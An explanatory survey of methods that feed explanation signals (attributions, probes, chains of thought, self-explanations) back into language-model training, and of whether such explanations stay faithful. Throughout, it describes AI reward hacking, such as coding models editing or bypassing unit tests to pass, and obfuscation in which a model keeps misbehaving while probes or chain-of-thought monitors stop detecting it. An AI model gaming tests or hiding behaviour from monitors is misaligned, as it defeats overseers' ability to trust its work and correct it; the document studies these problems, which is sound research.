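# Training AI models on their own explanations, and whether the explanations stay faithful

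## What counts as an explanation of a model, and how it can enter training

A large language model turns one text into another by running it through billions of numerical parameters, called weights, which training has adjusted step by step. Nobody wrote rules for the model that researchers could look up to see why it produced a particular output. As partial substitutes, they can score how much each part of the input mattered, read the model's internal state with a small classifier, read the reasoning that many models now write before they answer, or ask the model. An explanation signal is any information of this kind that is meant to show why a model produced an output.

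People have mostly used explanation signals to inspect finished models, but developers increasingly also feed them back into a model's prompts, its training data or the score that training maximizes. This can improve the model, but it can also teach the model to produce the signals its developers want without changing its underlying computation. Developers can't tell which has happened from the signals alone.

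### One failing test, four readings

Suppose a developer gives a coding model a repository where a bug in a date-parsing function makes one unit test fail. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of the software and checks the result. The model can fix the function, or it can edit the test so that it always passes. If an automatic scorer only counts passing tests, both choices get the full score. Editing the test is reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

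Real models do this. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from an OpenAI training run in which the model noticed that the tests checked only one function, judged a genuine solution hard, and made the function always return true. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a set of programming problems that are easy to cheat on and reports explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists tampering with the test harness among the recurring hacks in software tasks, along with writing code that works only on the tests the model can see.

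An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of the input influenced an output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define one simple version. Take the model's numerical score for the output, ℓ(x), blank out one token (a word or piece of a word), and record how far the score falls:

score of token i = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without token i)

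Each of these attribution methods estimates what the model would do without a feature by comparing the input with a reference, such as a row of zeros or an average input, and the choice of reference changes the result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They add that most attribution methods measure association and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

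A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. To build one for tampering, a developer collects runs where it is known whether tampering occurred, records the activations, and fits the classifier to tell the two groups apart. On a new run, the probe returns a probability of tampering. A good probe is evidence that the activations contain the information, but Madsen and colleagues point out that even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses it.

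The other two signals are text. A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A self-explanation is the model's own statement of what led to the answer, often written afterwards. In the notation of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a model with a chain of thought takes an input x, draws the reasoning r from p(r | x), and then draws the answer y from p(y | x, r), so the reasoning can influence the answer. A model that explains afterwards draws the explanation z from p(z | x, y), after the answer is fixed.

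Ideally, the four readings would come out like this:

| Explanation signal | The model repairs the parser | The model edits the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution for the edit | High scores on the error message and the faulty line | High scores on the line of the test that checks the date |
| Probe for tampering | Low, say 0.05 | High, say 0.9 |
| Chain of thought | Traces the error to swapped month and day | Notes that the parser is hard to fix and the test is editable |
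| Self-explanation | "I corrected the order of month and day" | "I changed the test so that it passes" |

Nothing in ordinary training guarantees any row of this table.

### Faithful, plausible, monitorable

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output, while plausibility is how convincing it is to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping the two separate. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but false explanation of how the model reached it. They also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

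The coding model can illustrate both mismatches. It might edit the test and explain that the test used an outdated date format. A reviewer would find this plausible, but the explanation is unfaithful if the model would have edited any failing test. An attribution might also give its highest score to a stray comment in an unrelated file. That looks like noise, but if deleting the comment makes the model repair the parser instead, the attribution correctly identified the comment as an influence on the model's choice.

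*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a plausible but misleading explanation from GPT-5.2. In a traffic dilemma where going straight kills four men and swerving kills four women, the model went straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a given property of a model's behavior from what it reads of the model. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), the property is some function of the final output, such as whether the code bypasses the unit tests, and a monitor tries to infer it from the chain of thought (CoT). A CoT monitor is usually a second language model that flags signs of misbehavior. Monitorability therefore depends on who is reading. *A Pragmatic Way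 to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) assesses whether the text is legible to a human reader and covers all the reasoning the answer needed, and treats this as separate from faithfulness.

If the coding model wrote "let me tidy up the test setup" every time it was about to cheat, the sentence would be a false account of its reasons, but a monitor that had learned the pattern would catch every case. Conversely, a chain of thought might record the cheating accurately in a language the monitor cannot read.

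Baker and colleagues relate these ideas more closely by defining faithfulness with respect to a particular property of the output. They find full faithfulness too strict, because only the complete set of activations would satisfy it, and hard to act on, because nobody knows the true reasoning process to compare against. Under their definition, a reading z is faithful with respect to a property v if z contains all the information relevant to predicting v; in statistical terms, z is a sufficient statistic for v. For the coding model, v might be "this patch tampers with the tests". The chain of thought can then leave out nearly everything about how the model parsed the code and still be faithful with respect to tampering.

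If a monitor predicts v accurately from z, then z is faithful with respect to v and legible to that monitor. If one monitor fails and another succeeds, z contains the information but is not legible to the first. If every existing monitor fails, we still don't know whether z is faithful, because a better monitor might succeed.

The restricted definition is more useful for catching cheats, but it counts the false sentence about tidying the test setup as faithful with respect to tampering, because that sentence predicts tampering perfectly. This definition concerns the information an explanation carries, while the older one concerns the computation itself. That information may be enough for someone who wants to know whether the model will cheat, but correcting the cause of the cheating requires more.

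Experiments show that evidence for one property does not carry over to another. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models analyze code for security flaws and asked a jury of three language models to grade the analyses. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the reference answer. On held-out cases from one model, it assigned the right grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a model's false claim that embedded null characters would cause a memory overflow. So a monitor can fail even when it has all the information it needs, and its failure is weak evidence about whether the reasoning was faithful.

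In their other study, a misleading hint from an authority sometimes changed a model's answer. A monitor correctly separated changed from unchanged answers, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A rule that used only the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the reasoning text may have contributed nothing to the monitor's accuracy.

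### Remove it and see

The basic test of faithfulness is to remove or alter whatever the explanation names and check whether the output changes. For example, if an attribution ranks the test file as the most important part of the input, but the model makes the same edit without that file, the attribution was wrong about what mattered.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) measures this with two numbers for highlighted passages, called rationales. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer on the full input x, and let r be the highlighted part.

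- Comprehensiveness is m(x) − m(x without r): how much confidence the model loses when the highlighted part goes. High is good.
- Sufficiency is m(x) − m(r): how much confidence it loses when only the highlighted part stays. Low is good.

If the coding model chooses an edit with probability 0.90, and removing the highlighted lines lowers that probability to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If keeping only the highlighted lines gives a probability of 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05.

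Their results on movie reviews show why the test is useful. Attention weights, which a model uses internally to weigh tokens against each other, matched the passages that people had marked as relevant better than scores from LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction (0.417 against 0.280). Random scores got 0.259, so LIME matched human judgments only slightly better than chance. Yet removing the tokens LIME chose reduced the model's confidence by 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random tokens. LIME's attributions were therefore less plausible than attention's but more faithful by this measure.

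A chain of thought allows the same treatment. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning off partway and asked for the answer at once. They also inserted mistakes, reworded the text, and replaced it with rows of dots. On algebra problems the reasoning changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of easier questions it did so less than 10% of the time, so the model had mostly settled on its answer before the reasoning began. *LIFT* (2025) writes the truncation test for step i as the drop in the answer's log-probability when that step and everything after it disappear:

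log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

In the running example, a developer would cut off the chain of thought just before the line that says the test can be edited, then check whether the model still edits the test.

A probe can be tested by removing its direction from the model's activations, as Li and colleagues did in their security study. Their probes identified which reasoning steps a text contained with high accuracy, but a classifier that saw only the text did about as well, so the accuracy alone showed little. They then replaced the activations along one probe's direction with an average value. The model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is limited causal evidence.

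A self-explanation is not part of the input, so a tester changes the circumstances it cites. If the coding model blames an outdated test, give it the same repository with a test that is plainly current. Mayne and colleagues built a general version. A second model predicts how the first will answer a slightly altered question, once without and once with its explanation of the original answer, and the measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

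(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80% to 86% would score 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 question pairs, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the explanations carried information about behavior. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

These tests can all mislead because an input with parts removed may be unlike anything the model saw in training. The model's reaction may then reflect the strangeness of the input more than the importance of what was removed. Madsen and colleagues therefore call an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effect of the intervention and training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention. Sun adds that a removal test may catch only one kind of dependence between explanation and output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*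 (2026) argues that a check must also be able to refute the explanation. Even then, the result is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation would be strictly faithful, since explanations simplify by definition.

### Five ways in

Much of the training at issue is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. No one has to show the model a correct answer. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, and Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the known solution to the combined problem:

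π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Here π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies the original probability of each possible output y by a factor that grows with its reward. An output that repairs the parser and one that edits the test get the same factor if both pass. But honest attempts to fix a hard bug often fail and edited tests rarely do, so tampering becomes more likely overall.

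An explanation can enter this process, or bypass it, at five places.

- The prompt. A developer can show the coding model the attribution for its last edit and ask it to try again, which leaves the weights alone. Sun used highlighted agreements and conflicts in the evidence to steer what a fact-checking model wrote about its own uncertainty. Prompts can also shape training: in "inoculation prompting", which Bhalla and colleagues test, the prompt openly requests an unwanted trait during training, so that the model need not learn it as a general habit, and developers drop the request afterwards.
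- The training data. A classifier can flag examples that show an unwanted property, and developers remove them or give them less weight. They can also write explanations into the examples for the model to imitate.
- The loss, the number that training drives down. Explanation regularization adds a term that grows as the model's attributions depart from those people consider right. The idea is old; DeYoung and colleagues trace it to text classifiers from 2007.
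- The reward. Baker and colleagues gave reward only when the tests passed and a CoT monitor raised no flag. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probe scores to reward a model for retracting or correcting its own false claims.
- The choice among finished outputs. The model produces several patches and a probe or monitor picks one. Baker and colleagues drew up to 32 attempts until one passed the monitor. The weights stay the same, though any tampering that gets through is by construction the kind the monitor misses.

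These uses differ in optimization pressure, the push training exerts on a quantity, directly or as a side effect. A loss or reward that includes the reading puts pressure on it at every training step. Selecting among finished outputs puts no pressure on the weights unless someone later trains on the selected outputs.

### Has the computation changed?

A tampering score s can enter training as a penalty in the reward, which becomes r(x, y) − λ·s(x, y), where λ sets the size of the penalty. Training then makes attempts with a high score less likely. Real repairs have a low score, but so does tampering that leaves no trace in the reading. If both pass the tests, they earn the same reward, and training reinforces both. Which one training finds depends on how common each was at the start and how easily the model can learn it.

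When training improves the reading, it may have changed the computation or only the reading. If the probe's score for tampering falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the model may have stopped editing tests, or it may still edit them with activations that the probe no longer detects. Obfuscation is a change after which a behavior continues but an explanation signal no longer shows it. In this toy case, a developer can check for it by comparing the test files before and after, but for most behavior that people worry about, there is no such file to compare.

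Researchers have taken four views of the practice. The first is that explanations are a useful training signal, because they can show a model what it got wrong, which a score alone cannot. The second is that a model's internal signals, such as probe scores, can serve as rewards, especially for behavior that a program can't easily check. The third is that explanations should stay out of training, because optimizing a model against them eventually makes them unreliable. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* repeats critics' nickname for the practice, "The Most Forbidden Technique". The fourth is that developers should train for faithfulness itself, by rewarding a model when its account of its own behavior proves accurate.

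## The view that explanations are a useful source of training signal

Many rules can fit the same training data, and ordinary training won't necessarily find the one people would endorse. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gives the example of a model meant to prioritize pneumonia patients by their risk of returning to hospital. The model learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthma was linked to lower risk in the hospital records because patients with asthma had received better care from the start, but medically they were in more danger. Training on more records of the same kind would have reinforced the rule. A doctor who saw that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk could have spotted the mistake at once.

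People who want to train on explanations have cases like this in mind. They expect that a model that learns which part of the input misled it will make fewer mistakes, especially on data unlike its training data. Most of the evidence dates from 2017 to 2024 and concerns models far weaker than today's. It shows that the approach can work, but it is a poor guide to how much the approach would improve a current model.

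### Key words in the prompt

The lightest way to use explanations is to improve a model's output without changing its weights. Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduced AMPLIFY, which turns attributions into hints inside a prompt, in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*. They tested it on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI's large models of the time. Attributions for models of that size take a lot of computation, and outsiders couldn't see the models' internals, so AMPLIFY takes its attributions from a small proxy model.

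1. Choose the proxy. Krishna and colleagues mostly used GPT-2, with about 125 million parameters against GPT-3's 175 billion, after training it further on the task.
2. Choose the examples. Collect labeled questions that the large model gets wrong, and rank them by how confidently the proxy gets them wrong. The ranking score is the proxy's probability for its wrong label minus its probability for the correct one. If the proxy gives 0.8 to "not sarcastic" and 0.2 to the correct "sarcastic", the score is 0.6. The highest scores go into the prompt.
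3. Compute attributions. For each example, work out how much each word contributes to the proxy's score for the correct label. The default method multiplies each input value by its gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as that value changes. Keep the top few words, usually five.
4. Build the prompt. Put the words into a stock sentence, which says that they are important clues to the correct answer, and place it between the question and its answer. A handful of such examples, at most ten, then precede the question that the large model has to answer.

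One test question describes a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is sometimes supposed to touch the battery, but the red wire never is. Both wires touch it, and the model has to say whether a typical person would say that the red wire caused the short circuit. GPT-3.5 got this wrong with both an ordinary prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt, whose examples include reasoning written by people. With the AMPLIFY prompt, it picked out "never supposed" among its clues and answered correctly.

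Krishna and colleagues put the overall improvement at about 10 to 25%. For GPT-3.5 the percentages of correct answers were:

| Task | Answers only | Chain of thought | AMPLIFY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal Judgment (what caused an event) | 57.8 | 63.1 | 76.3 |
| Salient Translation Error Detection | 43.2 | 54.7 | 60.8 |
| Snarks (which sentence is sarcastic) | 75.0 | 69.4 | 91.6 |
| Coin Flip (symbolic reasoning) | 52.9 | 61.0 | 65.3 |
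| Formal Fallacies (is an argument valid) | 51.4 | 54.6 | 59.9 |
| Ruin Names (comical edits of names) | 69.6 | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 75.7 | 75.2 | 77.9 |

The largest single gain was GPT-3's on Snarks, from 52.7% to 80.5%. The smallest gains in the table were on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, AMPLIFY raised accuracy only from 22.7% to 27.4%, while chain-of-thought prompting reached 43.5%. Krishna and colleagues had expected this, since a list of important words can't convey a multi-step calculation.

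The Snarks result is uncertain because the test set appears to be small. Scores move in steps of about 2.8 points, which implies 36 questions, so the rise from 75.0% to 91.6% would be six more correct answers. The choice of examples also matters a great deal. GPT-3.5 averaged 60.8% across the seven tasks with no explanations, 62.0% with examples picked at random, and 72.7% with the examples that the proxy got most confidently wrong. There is no result for a prompt with those same hard examples and no key words, which would separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the key words.

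The proxy, GPT-2, was also bad at the tasks. Even after training, it scored 47.2% on Snarks, where guessing gives 50%, and 29.1% on CommonsenseQA. Prompts that included key words from its attributions still helped GPT-3.5. The key words may have contributed to that improvement, but they described the workings of a different and much worse model.

*Self-AMPLIFY* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) removed the proxy. It used models of at most 7 billion parameters, small enough to compute attributions on directly, so the key words came from the same model that then read them. It also tried explanations in the model's own words. In one version, the model listed the most important words itself. In another, it received the correct answer and wrote a short step-by-step justification. The examples could be questions the model had answered correctly as well as ones it had got wrong.

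The written justifications did best on average. With them, Mistral-7B rose from 60.7% to 67.6% on CommonsenseQA, and from 36.1% to 72.2% on Snarks when given examples it had answered incorrectly. Zephyr-7B, given examples it had answered correctly, rose only from 36.1% to 38.9% on Snarks. It sometimes did better with the old proxy's key words than with its own explanations. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, gained almost nothing from any kind of explanation, perhaps because its reasoning was too weak to make use of them.

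Those figures come from single runs, but Bhan and colleagues repeated the paper's most useful comparison ten times. On Mistral-7B, three methods of finding key words averaged between 57.5% and 57.7%, while words chosen at random averaged 54.6%. The content of the explanation therefore added about three percentage points. They did not assess the quality of the explanations, and they advise readers to treat them with caution.

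### Reasoning that ends in the right answer

A better prompt has to be included with every question, whereas training stores the improvement in the model's weights. Two years before *Self-AMPLIFY*, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on its own explanations. The method, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a large set of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples of reasoning. The model writes out reasoning and an answer for every question. The developers discard the attempts with wrong answers and fine-tune the model (train it further) on the rest. The improved model then attempts the questions again, and the cycle repeats until accuracy stops rising. Each round of training starts from the original model.

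Zelikman and colleagues show that this approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The quantity to maximize is the expected number of correct answers:

J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the correct answer to question xᵢ, and the expectation E runs over the reasoning r̂ᵢ and the answer ŷᵢ that the model might produce. The expression 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, is:

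∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Wrong attempts add nothing to the training signal, just as when the developers discard them. Training makes correct attempts more likely, including their reasoning, regardless of how good that reasoning is.

The loop alone stops improving the model, because questions the model never answers correctly never enter the training data. STaR adds a step that Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization, in which they show the model the correct answer to each question it got wrong before it writes its reasoning. One of their examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model has to write reasoning that leads to that answer. The developers then delete the mark and train on the result as if the model had reached the answer unaided. This reasoning comes from p(r | x, y), like a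 self-explanation written after the answer, and training makes the model more likely to write it before the answer, under p(r | x).

STaR's gains on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, were large for 2022. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with a few worked examples and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR raised this to 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger. On addition problems of up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a version trained without reasoning. GPT-J still did poorly on school math, scoring 5.8% when trained on answers alone and 10.7% with STaR, and rationalization made little difference there.

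A filter that checks only answers lets bad reasoning through. CommonsenseQA offers five choices, so a random guess is right one time in five. Asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel ran up to its home, the model wrote: "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree." In a variant that left some of the hints in the training data, the model had to say where a man was waiting for his wife to arrive from France. It argued for the airport, then gave the hinted answer, "train station". Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling with more randomness to collect more correct answers. This brought in more correct answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. So the quality of the reasoning affected performance, even though the filter didn't check it.

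Crowdworkers were 30% more likely to prefer the trained model's explanations to those the model wrote before training, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to ensure that the reasoning reflects the model's internal processing. The model could settle on an answer at once, for biased reasons, and then write an unbiased justification.

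STaR's loop is the part of this history closest to current practice. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, the study of OpenAI's coding runs, describes reinforcement learning that also rewards a model's reasoning based on its outcome. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, covers two successors to STaR. V-STaR also keeps the incorrect solutions and uses them to train a verifier, a model that learns to prefer correct solutions. In Quiet-STaR, the model generates a short piece of reasoning alongside each token it predicts. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) extends the same method of sampling and checking from single chains of reasoning to strategies for reasoning.

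### Penalizing the wrong reasons

STaR can discourage a bad reason only when it leads to a wrong answer. The pneumonia model's reason gave right answers throughout the training data. For such cases Ross and colleagues put the explanation itself into the loss. Someone marks the parts of each input that ought not to matter, and training penalizes the model for being sensitive to them:

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

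The index n runs over training examples, k over the possible classes, j over the parts of an input (such as pixels), and i over the weights θ.

- The opening term is the usual loss for right answers. yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. The term shrinks as the correct class becomes more probable.
- The middle term is for right reasons. Aₙⱼ is 1 where the annotator has marked part j of example n as irrelevant, and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how much the model's log-probabilities, added up over the classes, would shift if that part changed slightly. Squaring makes shifts in either direction count, and λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty.
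- The last term keeps the weights small, a standard precaution against overfitting, with strength λ₂.

If A is zero everywhere, the method reduces to ordinary training. The loss penalizes sensitivity to irrelevant parts of the input but doesn't reward sensitivity to relevant ones, because a model can rightly have small gradients everywhere when the input is far from the decision boundary.

The best-known test used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues put a small gray square in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade revealed the digit. It was 255 minus 25 times the digit's value, so a 3 had a shade of 180 and a 7 had a shade of 80. In the test images, the shade was random. A small network that scored 96% on the ordinary test set scored 99.6% on the altered training images but only 55% on the altered test images. Attributions showed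 that the squares caused the drop. In one case, the square led the network to read a 7 as a 3. When the mask A covered the squares, test accuracy returned to the level of the ordinary dataset.

They found the same pattern with medical data. They attached four measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumors, so that either set of features could predict the class. The network's accuracy on test data averaged 92%, but fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements. After training with a mask over those measurements, the network was almost equally accurate with and without them.

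Making masks takes work, so Ross and colleagues also tried training without them. They trained a model, marked the inputs it relied on most as forbidden, trained another, and so on, producing a series of models that are accurate for different reasons. On the doctored digits, a single extra round recovered normal accuracy, although models from some later rounds began relying on the squares again. An expert still has to review the series and choose the model that relies on the most sensible features.

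In those experiments, the experimenters had planted the shortcut and knew exactly where it was. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) used ordinary text with no planted shortcuts. It compared many versions of explanation regularization, which differed in how they computed attributions and how they measured the mismatch between those attributions and the words people had marked as important. The models learned to judge the sentiment of short film reviews, or whether one sentence follows from another, and Joshi and colleagues then tested them on familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

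No version did significantly better than ordinary training on data like the training data, but some did much better on unfamiliar data. A version whose criterion was the average absolute mismatch between attributions and human markings raised accuracy on long film reviews from 89.8% to 95.5%. On an unfamiliar inference dataset, the best version raised the score from 46.2 to 55.3. Its criterion requires only that important words rank above unimportant ones, and the same criterion lowered accuracy on the long film reviews to 84.5%. One version lowered it to 74.7%. A developer would have had trouble picking the right version in advance, since all of them did about equally well on familiar film reviews.

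Human annotations don't have to be expensive. When Joshi and colleagues replaced word-by-word annotations with a general dictionary of emotional words, the best score on the long reviews stayed about the same, at 95.8%. But on templated tests of specific language skills, training with the dictionary mostly did worse than ordinary training.

Pictures gave a similar result. In 2023, Rao, Böhle and colleagues, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, drew boxes around objects and trained image models to keep their attributions inside them. Their preferred loss rises as the share of positive attribution inside the box falls:

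share inside = (positive attribution inside the box) / (positive attribution in the whole image)

This lets the model use anything inside the box, and the method worked almost as well with boxes drawn 50% too large. A test of shortcuts used a dataset in which every waterbird in the training pictures has water behind it and every landbird has land, while the test pictures mix birds and backgrounds. Compared with training without guidance, drawing boxes on just 1% of the training pictures raised the share of waterbirds on land that the model recognized from 43.4% to 56.1%, and overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%.

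On two standard photo collections, where test pictures resemble training pictures, Rao and colleagues mostly found a trade-off between accuracy and focus, though a few models improved in both. They explain that context helps when it is equally reliable in training and testing. If most bicycles in both the training and test pictures have riders, barring a model from using the rider as a clue makes bicycles harder to recognize. The same reasoning accounts for the results in *ER-Test*. Guidance helps once a shortcut stops working, but until then it may hurt performance.

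Work since 2025 supports a more cautious view. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four small language models on six datasets with a loss that pulls the models' attention weights toward human highlights. BERT, an older model, improved on topics it had not seen in training, but results varied by task and by model. Sufficiency, which measures how well a highlighted passage supports the prediction by itself, did not predict where highlights would help. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports training image classifiers on a 100-class version of ImageNet so that their attributions stay the same when a picture is flipped. The attributions became much more stable, but accuracy fell slightly. That may be acceptable to someone who cares mainly about explanations, but not to someone who wants explanations to improve performance.

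### What the view needs to be true

Nearly all of the new information in these methods comes from people. AMPLIFY and STaR rely on known correct answers, and the methods that change the loss rely on masks, highlights and boxes. The explanation mainly directs that information to the right place. This supports the view, because a few marked examples can help a lot, as the 1% of bird pictures did. It also limits the methods, because somebody has to know which reasons are bad, and people can't draw a mask for a shortcut they haven't noticed.

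People who hold this view need explanations to improve the model's performance on unseen data, which a test set can measure, but they don't need the explanations to be true. When Krishna and colleagues filled AMPLIFY's prompts with the examples whose attributions were most faithful to the proxy, GPT-3.5 averaged 69.7%, three points lower than it did with prompts built from the proxy's most confident errors. Ross and colleagues start from a stronger premise, that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behavior, correcting them should correct the behavior. But they also judged success by test accuracy, and it takes separate tests to find out whether such gains come from better reasons. A developer who held this view and trained the date-parsing model on explanations would count the training a success if more of the model's patches passed tests it could neither see nor edit, even if its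 account of how it wrote them was wrong.

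## The view that a model's internal signals can be used as rewards

Some of what developers want from a model can't be reliably detected in its output. For example, a hidden test can show that a patch to a date parser works, but not whether the model fixed the parser only because it recognized a test, and would tamper with the test file in a real repository. If the model's activations carry that information, a probe might read it, and training could then reward the model for acting for the right reason.

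Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) at Google DeepMind, has argued for researching the use of internal signals as rewards. He points out that all training optimizes a proxy for the desired behavior. Developers accept this for outputs but avoid it for the chain of thought, and he sees no reason in principle to forbid it for activations. Whether it works depends on facts that nobody has established yet. He isn't sure that it would do more good than harm in training the most capable models, and he doesn't expect their developers to adopt it soon.

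His main argument is that a probe is good enough if fooling it is harder than learning the wanted behavior. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends to take the easiest route to a better score. Suppose training penalizes the coding model whenever a probe detects tampering. If the model can almost repair the parser already, learning to finish the job may be easier than learning to tamper unnoticed, and a mediocre probe may be enough. If the bug is far beyond the model, honest attempts get no reward, and training can reinforce only undetected tampering. The probe would then have to withstand any method of evasion that training could find.

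### Choosing what an example teaches

Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability tools, has built a research program called intentional design on similar reasoning. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, complains that developers pick data and a reward, train the model, and only then find out what it learned. He wants them to see what each example is about to teach the model, and to intervene.

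His illustration is a text that does basic math in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at math, and also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire takes the update from one text apart with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features that people can label. The score for feature i is

mean over tokens t of aᵢₜ · (fᵢ · gₜ)

Here aᵢₜ is how active the feature is at token t, fᵢ is the feature's direction, and gₜ is the gradient at that token. A score far from zero means training on the text would affect that feature. For the pirate text, the affected features also included ones for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So".

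McGrath writes that deleting the pirate part of the update and keeping the math eventually fails, because pirate talk still fits the training data and the model learns another way to represent it. He therefore advises developers not to fight gradient descent, but to arrange training so that the behavior they want is also easy to learn.

### Paying a model to correct itself

Goodfire's first demonstration dealt with hallucinations, which are false claims that a model states as fact. Rewarding accuracy directly takes a lot of work, because every claim has to be looked up and a long answer contains dozens. Prasad and colleagues instead based the reward on probes, a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). They applied it to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters.

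1. Label the data. Gemma answered about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history, up to four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, extracted nearly 5 million checkable claims and looked them up on the web. It found support for 65% and none for 23%, and couldn't settle the rest.
2. Locate and classify the claims. A localization probe reads Gemma's activations and marks where each claim begins and ends. A classification probe then estimates the probability that the claim is false. Given one false and one true claim from validation data, it gave the false one the higher score 94% of the time.
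3. Ask for a repair. If that probability is at least 0.7, the model sees the claim again in a separate prompt and chooses to maintain, correct or retract it. A correction must supply the right fact. A retraction only has to say what was wrong and admit uncertainty.
4. Grade the repair. One probe estimates the probability that a correction succeeded, and another does the same for retractions. They learned from Gemini's grades of about 630,000 earlier attempts. During training they read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model can't raise its reward by altering its own activations.
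5. Update the weights. The model writes 32 repairs for each flagged claim, and training makes the ones with the highest rewards more likely.

The probes don't set the reward alone. The original Gemma also acts as a judge, and illegible repairs earn −0.2 while vague ones earn 0. So does maintaining the claim. For the others, if p is the probe's probability of success, the rewards are

correction: clip(p, 0.1, 0.95)

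retraction: 0.65 · clip(p − λ, 0.1, 0.95)

where "clip" holds a value between the two limits. A correction that passes the basic check for substance but fails a stricter one can earn at most 0.65. Retracting is the easier skill, and without a handicap the model could retract everything. The number λ therefore goes up whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the repairs, and down when they make up less:

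λ (next step) = λ + 0.2 · (share of retractions − 0.4)

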